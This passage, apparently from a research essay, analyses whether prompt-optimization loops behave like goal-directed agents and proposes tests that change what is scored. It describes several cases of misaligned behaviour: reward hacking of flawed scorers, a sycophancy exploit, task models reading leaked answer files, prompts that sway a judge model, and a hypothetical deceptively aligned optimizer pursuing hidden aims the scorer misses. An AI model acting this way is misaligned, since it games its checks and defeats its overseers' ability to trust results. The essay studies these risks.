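Drexler's argument that optimization reduces side effects applies only when the objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalizes side effects. Most prompt scorers measure only whether the answer is right. In Han and Kim's experiments, the optimized prompts often led the task model to break a formatting rule that the scorer did not check.

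Drexler warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. Tuning a whole pipeline on one outcome could plausibly produce such behaviour. Suppose the shop uses three services to summarize, sort and answer messages, and a loop rewrites all three prompts to increase the share of customers who don't write again. The summaries might start to leave out secondary complaints, and the replies might make it tedious to respond, even if none of the three services aims to silence customers. If the shop corrected the replies but kept the same score, the loop might find another way to discourage messages, which is the kind of persistence Flint's definition describes.

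The shop could reduce this risk by scoring the services separately for complete summaries, correct queues and accurate answers. There is little evidence so far that prompt searches produce coordinated behaviour across stages. In the two-stage systems that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, the best prompt for one stage never depended significantly on the prompt for the other.

### Three accounts of the optimizer model's role

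One account is that the optimizer model is a good mutation operator that writes varied, readable prompts, and the loop's code supplies the direction by choosing among them. EvoPrompt works this way, and on HelpSteer2 it gained more than methods that show the model its scores. Hu and Tang's results also fit, because most later rewrites were no improvement and the loop made progress only by rejecting them. But selection can't explain the improvements in Melcer and colleagues' unvalidated runs, where the code accepted every rewrite, so the direction had to come from what the optimizer model wrote.

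A second possibility is that the optimizer model infers what the scorer rewards and chooses edits that should raise the score. Agrawal and colleagues lean towards this view when they attribute GEPA's efficiency to what a model can learn from written feedback. The accurate sycophancy prompt supports it, as does the deletion of correct tax rules after a faulty answer key penalized them. Still, a model can respond to feedback without planning in this way. OPRO's optimizer model, for example, seems to have imitated the prompts at the end of its list, which happened to be the best ones.

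The optimizer model may instead mostly repeat habits. Ma and colleagues come closest to this position, having found that GPT-4's critiques reflected its existing beliefs more than the actual errors. Everitt and colleagues describe the corresponding distinction in psychology, where habitual behaviour is less sensitive than goal-directed behaviour to the value of its outcome. A model that always recommends careful reasoning will often improve a prompt, but a habit can't produce the exact names of a company's queues.

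### Changing what is scored

These accounts predict different results when only the scoring changes. The idea for such a test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

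The shop could apply this test to each part of its loop, again using records that put late refunds in either "billing" or "account":

1. For the proposals, it gives the optimizer model the same parent prompt with feedback from one version or the other, and collects 100 rewrites from each before any selection.
2. For the selected prompt, it gives the code one fixed pool of candidates, scores them against each version, and sees which prompt the code keeps.
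3. For the task model, it holds the prompt fixed while the records change, then holds the records fixed while the prompt changes.

The table shows what each account predicts for a complete search if "billing" is the optimizer model's usual guess.

| Account | Rewrites before selection | Prompt the code keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The loop supplies the direction | Varied, with a similar mix of rules under both versions | Matches the records in use |
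| The model reasons about the scorer | Mostly match the records in use | Matches the records in use |
| The model repeats habits | Nearly all "billing" under both versions | Rarely matches the "account" records, because few candidates do |

The shop can't tell from the kept prompt alone whether the optimizer model reasons about the scorer or supplies varied candidates, so the shop has to look at the rewrites before selection. The parent prompt has to stay the same because an edited parent would carry the effects of earlier selection into the new rewrites. The optimizer model also needs some way to find out about the change to the scorer, a requirement Kenton and colleagues make for their agents too. EvoPrompt's optimizer model never sees scores, so unchanged proposals wouldn't show that it was unable to pursue a score.

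Three earlier results cover parts of this test. In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, the proposals showed little sign of following the false answers, though the selected prompts may have done so in one exploratory comparison. This fits the habit account, but the answers contained too little reusable information to rule out the other two accounts.

On Banking77, Yang and Shi changed the meta-prompt and kept the scorer the same. The large gain from asking the optimizer model to copy facts shows that it could use the feedback but often hadn't. Selection couldn't correct for this while every candidate scored zero. To complete the test, an experimenter could replace the category names with arbitrary codes. The proposals would almost certainly include the codes, but copying a code from an error report requires very little reasoning about the scorer.

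Biddulph and Carroll's planted flaws provide the best evidence for means-end reasoning, because the sycophancy prompt described the reward rule so accurately. But the search had selected that prompt, so it doesn't show how often the optimizer model proposed an exploit. The sanitized prompts partly test whether the task model pursues the reward independently. Exploitation generally fell when the instructions for it were removed and the scorer stayed the same, so the task model was following the prompt. A search with the reward rule reversed would show whether the optimizer model's proposals also change with the scorer.

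### Limits on what a loop can pursue

A short run gives the optimizer model few rounds in which to carry out a long-term plan. In most of these methods, the model's only information about earlier requests is what the code puts in its input. A plan that took several rounds would have to be carried in the prompts or the scored history, unless the model produced the same plan each time. If the code keeps only strict improvements, it will also discard any edit that lowers the score now to raise it later. GEPA's pool is less strict and can keep a prompt with a low average score if it does best on a few examples.

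Keeping the scorer fixed prevents the loop from changing how prompts are scored, but the loop can still exploit flaws in the scoring. The protection also depends on what the task model can access. In Wahi's early runs, some task models found the expected answers in leftover files. When the scorer is a judging model, its input includes the task model's answers, so a prompt can influence the judge through them.

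A person can find and delete an explicit exploit in a readable prompt, but Han and Kim's study showed that a prompt's text doesn't always reveal the behaviour it causes.

These limits weaken if the loop keeps running on live messages. A bad candidate prompt then sends real customers to the wrong queue, instead of just failing a test as it would in an offline search, and the customers' reactions become the next round's feedback. Demski regards such problems as control, because each choice has consequences of its own and can change the options available later. Drexler's argument requires a task that is bounded in time, and this one no longer is.

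### An optimizer model with aims of its own

The goal discussed so far is the one the meta-prompt gives the optimizer model. Everitt and colleagues studied only goals given in a prompt, and note that training may also make models tend to be honest, keep answers short or finish quickly. Such tendencies could already affect prompt search. For example, an honest optimizer model might refuse to write a rule to flatter trusting users, even if it knew the rule would raise the score.

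Selection offers limited protection against a harmful aim, because the code can choose only among the candidates it receives. Suppose all eight candidates include an instruction for the task model to mention the shop's extended warranty, and the instruction doesn't affect the sorting score. The code will then keep a prompt with that instruction. If only some candidates contain the instruction and it lowers their scores, the code will tend to choose a candidate without it. An optimizer model with its own aims would therefore have the most freedom to pursue them in ways the scorer doesn't measure.

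A harder case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues its training objective as a means to some other end. A deceptively aligned optimizer model might write excellent prompts so that people kept using it. It would pass the change-the-score test because following the score would be part of its plan. None of the prompt-search experiments described here tested for this, so they provide no evidence that it happens and little evidence that it doesn't.

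The shop could at least check whether the warranty sentence reflects an aim or a habit by deleting it and banning the word "warranty". A model with a habit would probably drop the subject or repeat the familiar phrase, while a model with the goal of selling warranties might recommend "extra protection" instead. Finding another means to the same end is better evidence of a goal than repetition, though a less capable model might have the goal and fail to find another way.

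*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this confusion between ability and aims by combining behavioural tests with probes, which read information from a model's internal activations. The agent in that study coped well with changes to its environment that kept the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. Probing an optimizer model the same way would require access to its activations, which API users generally don't have.
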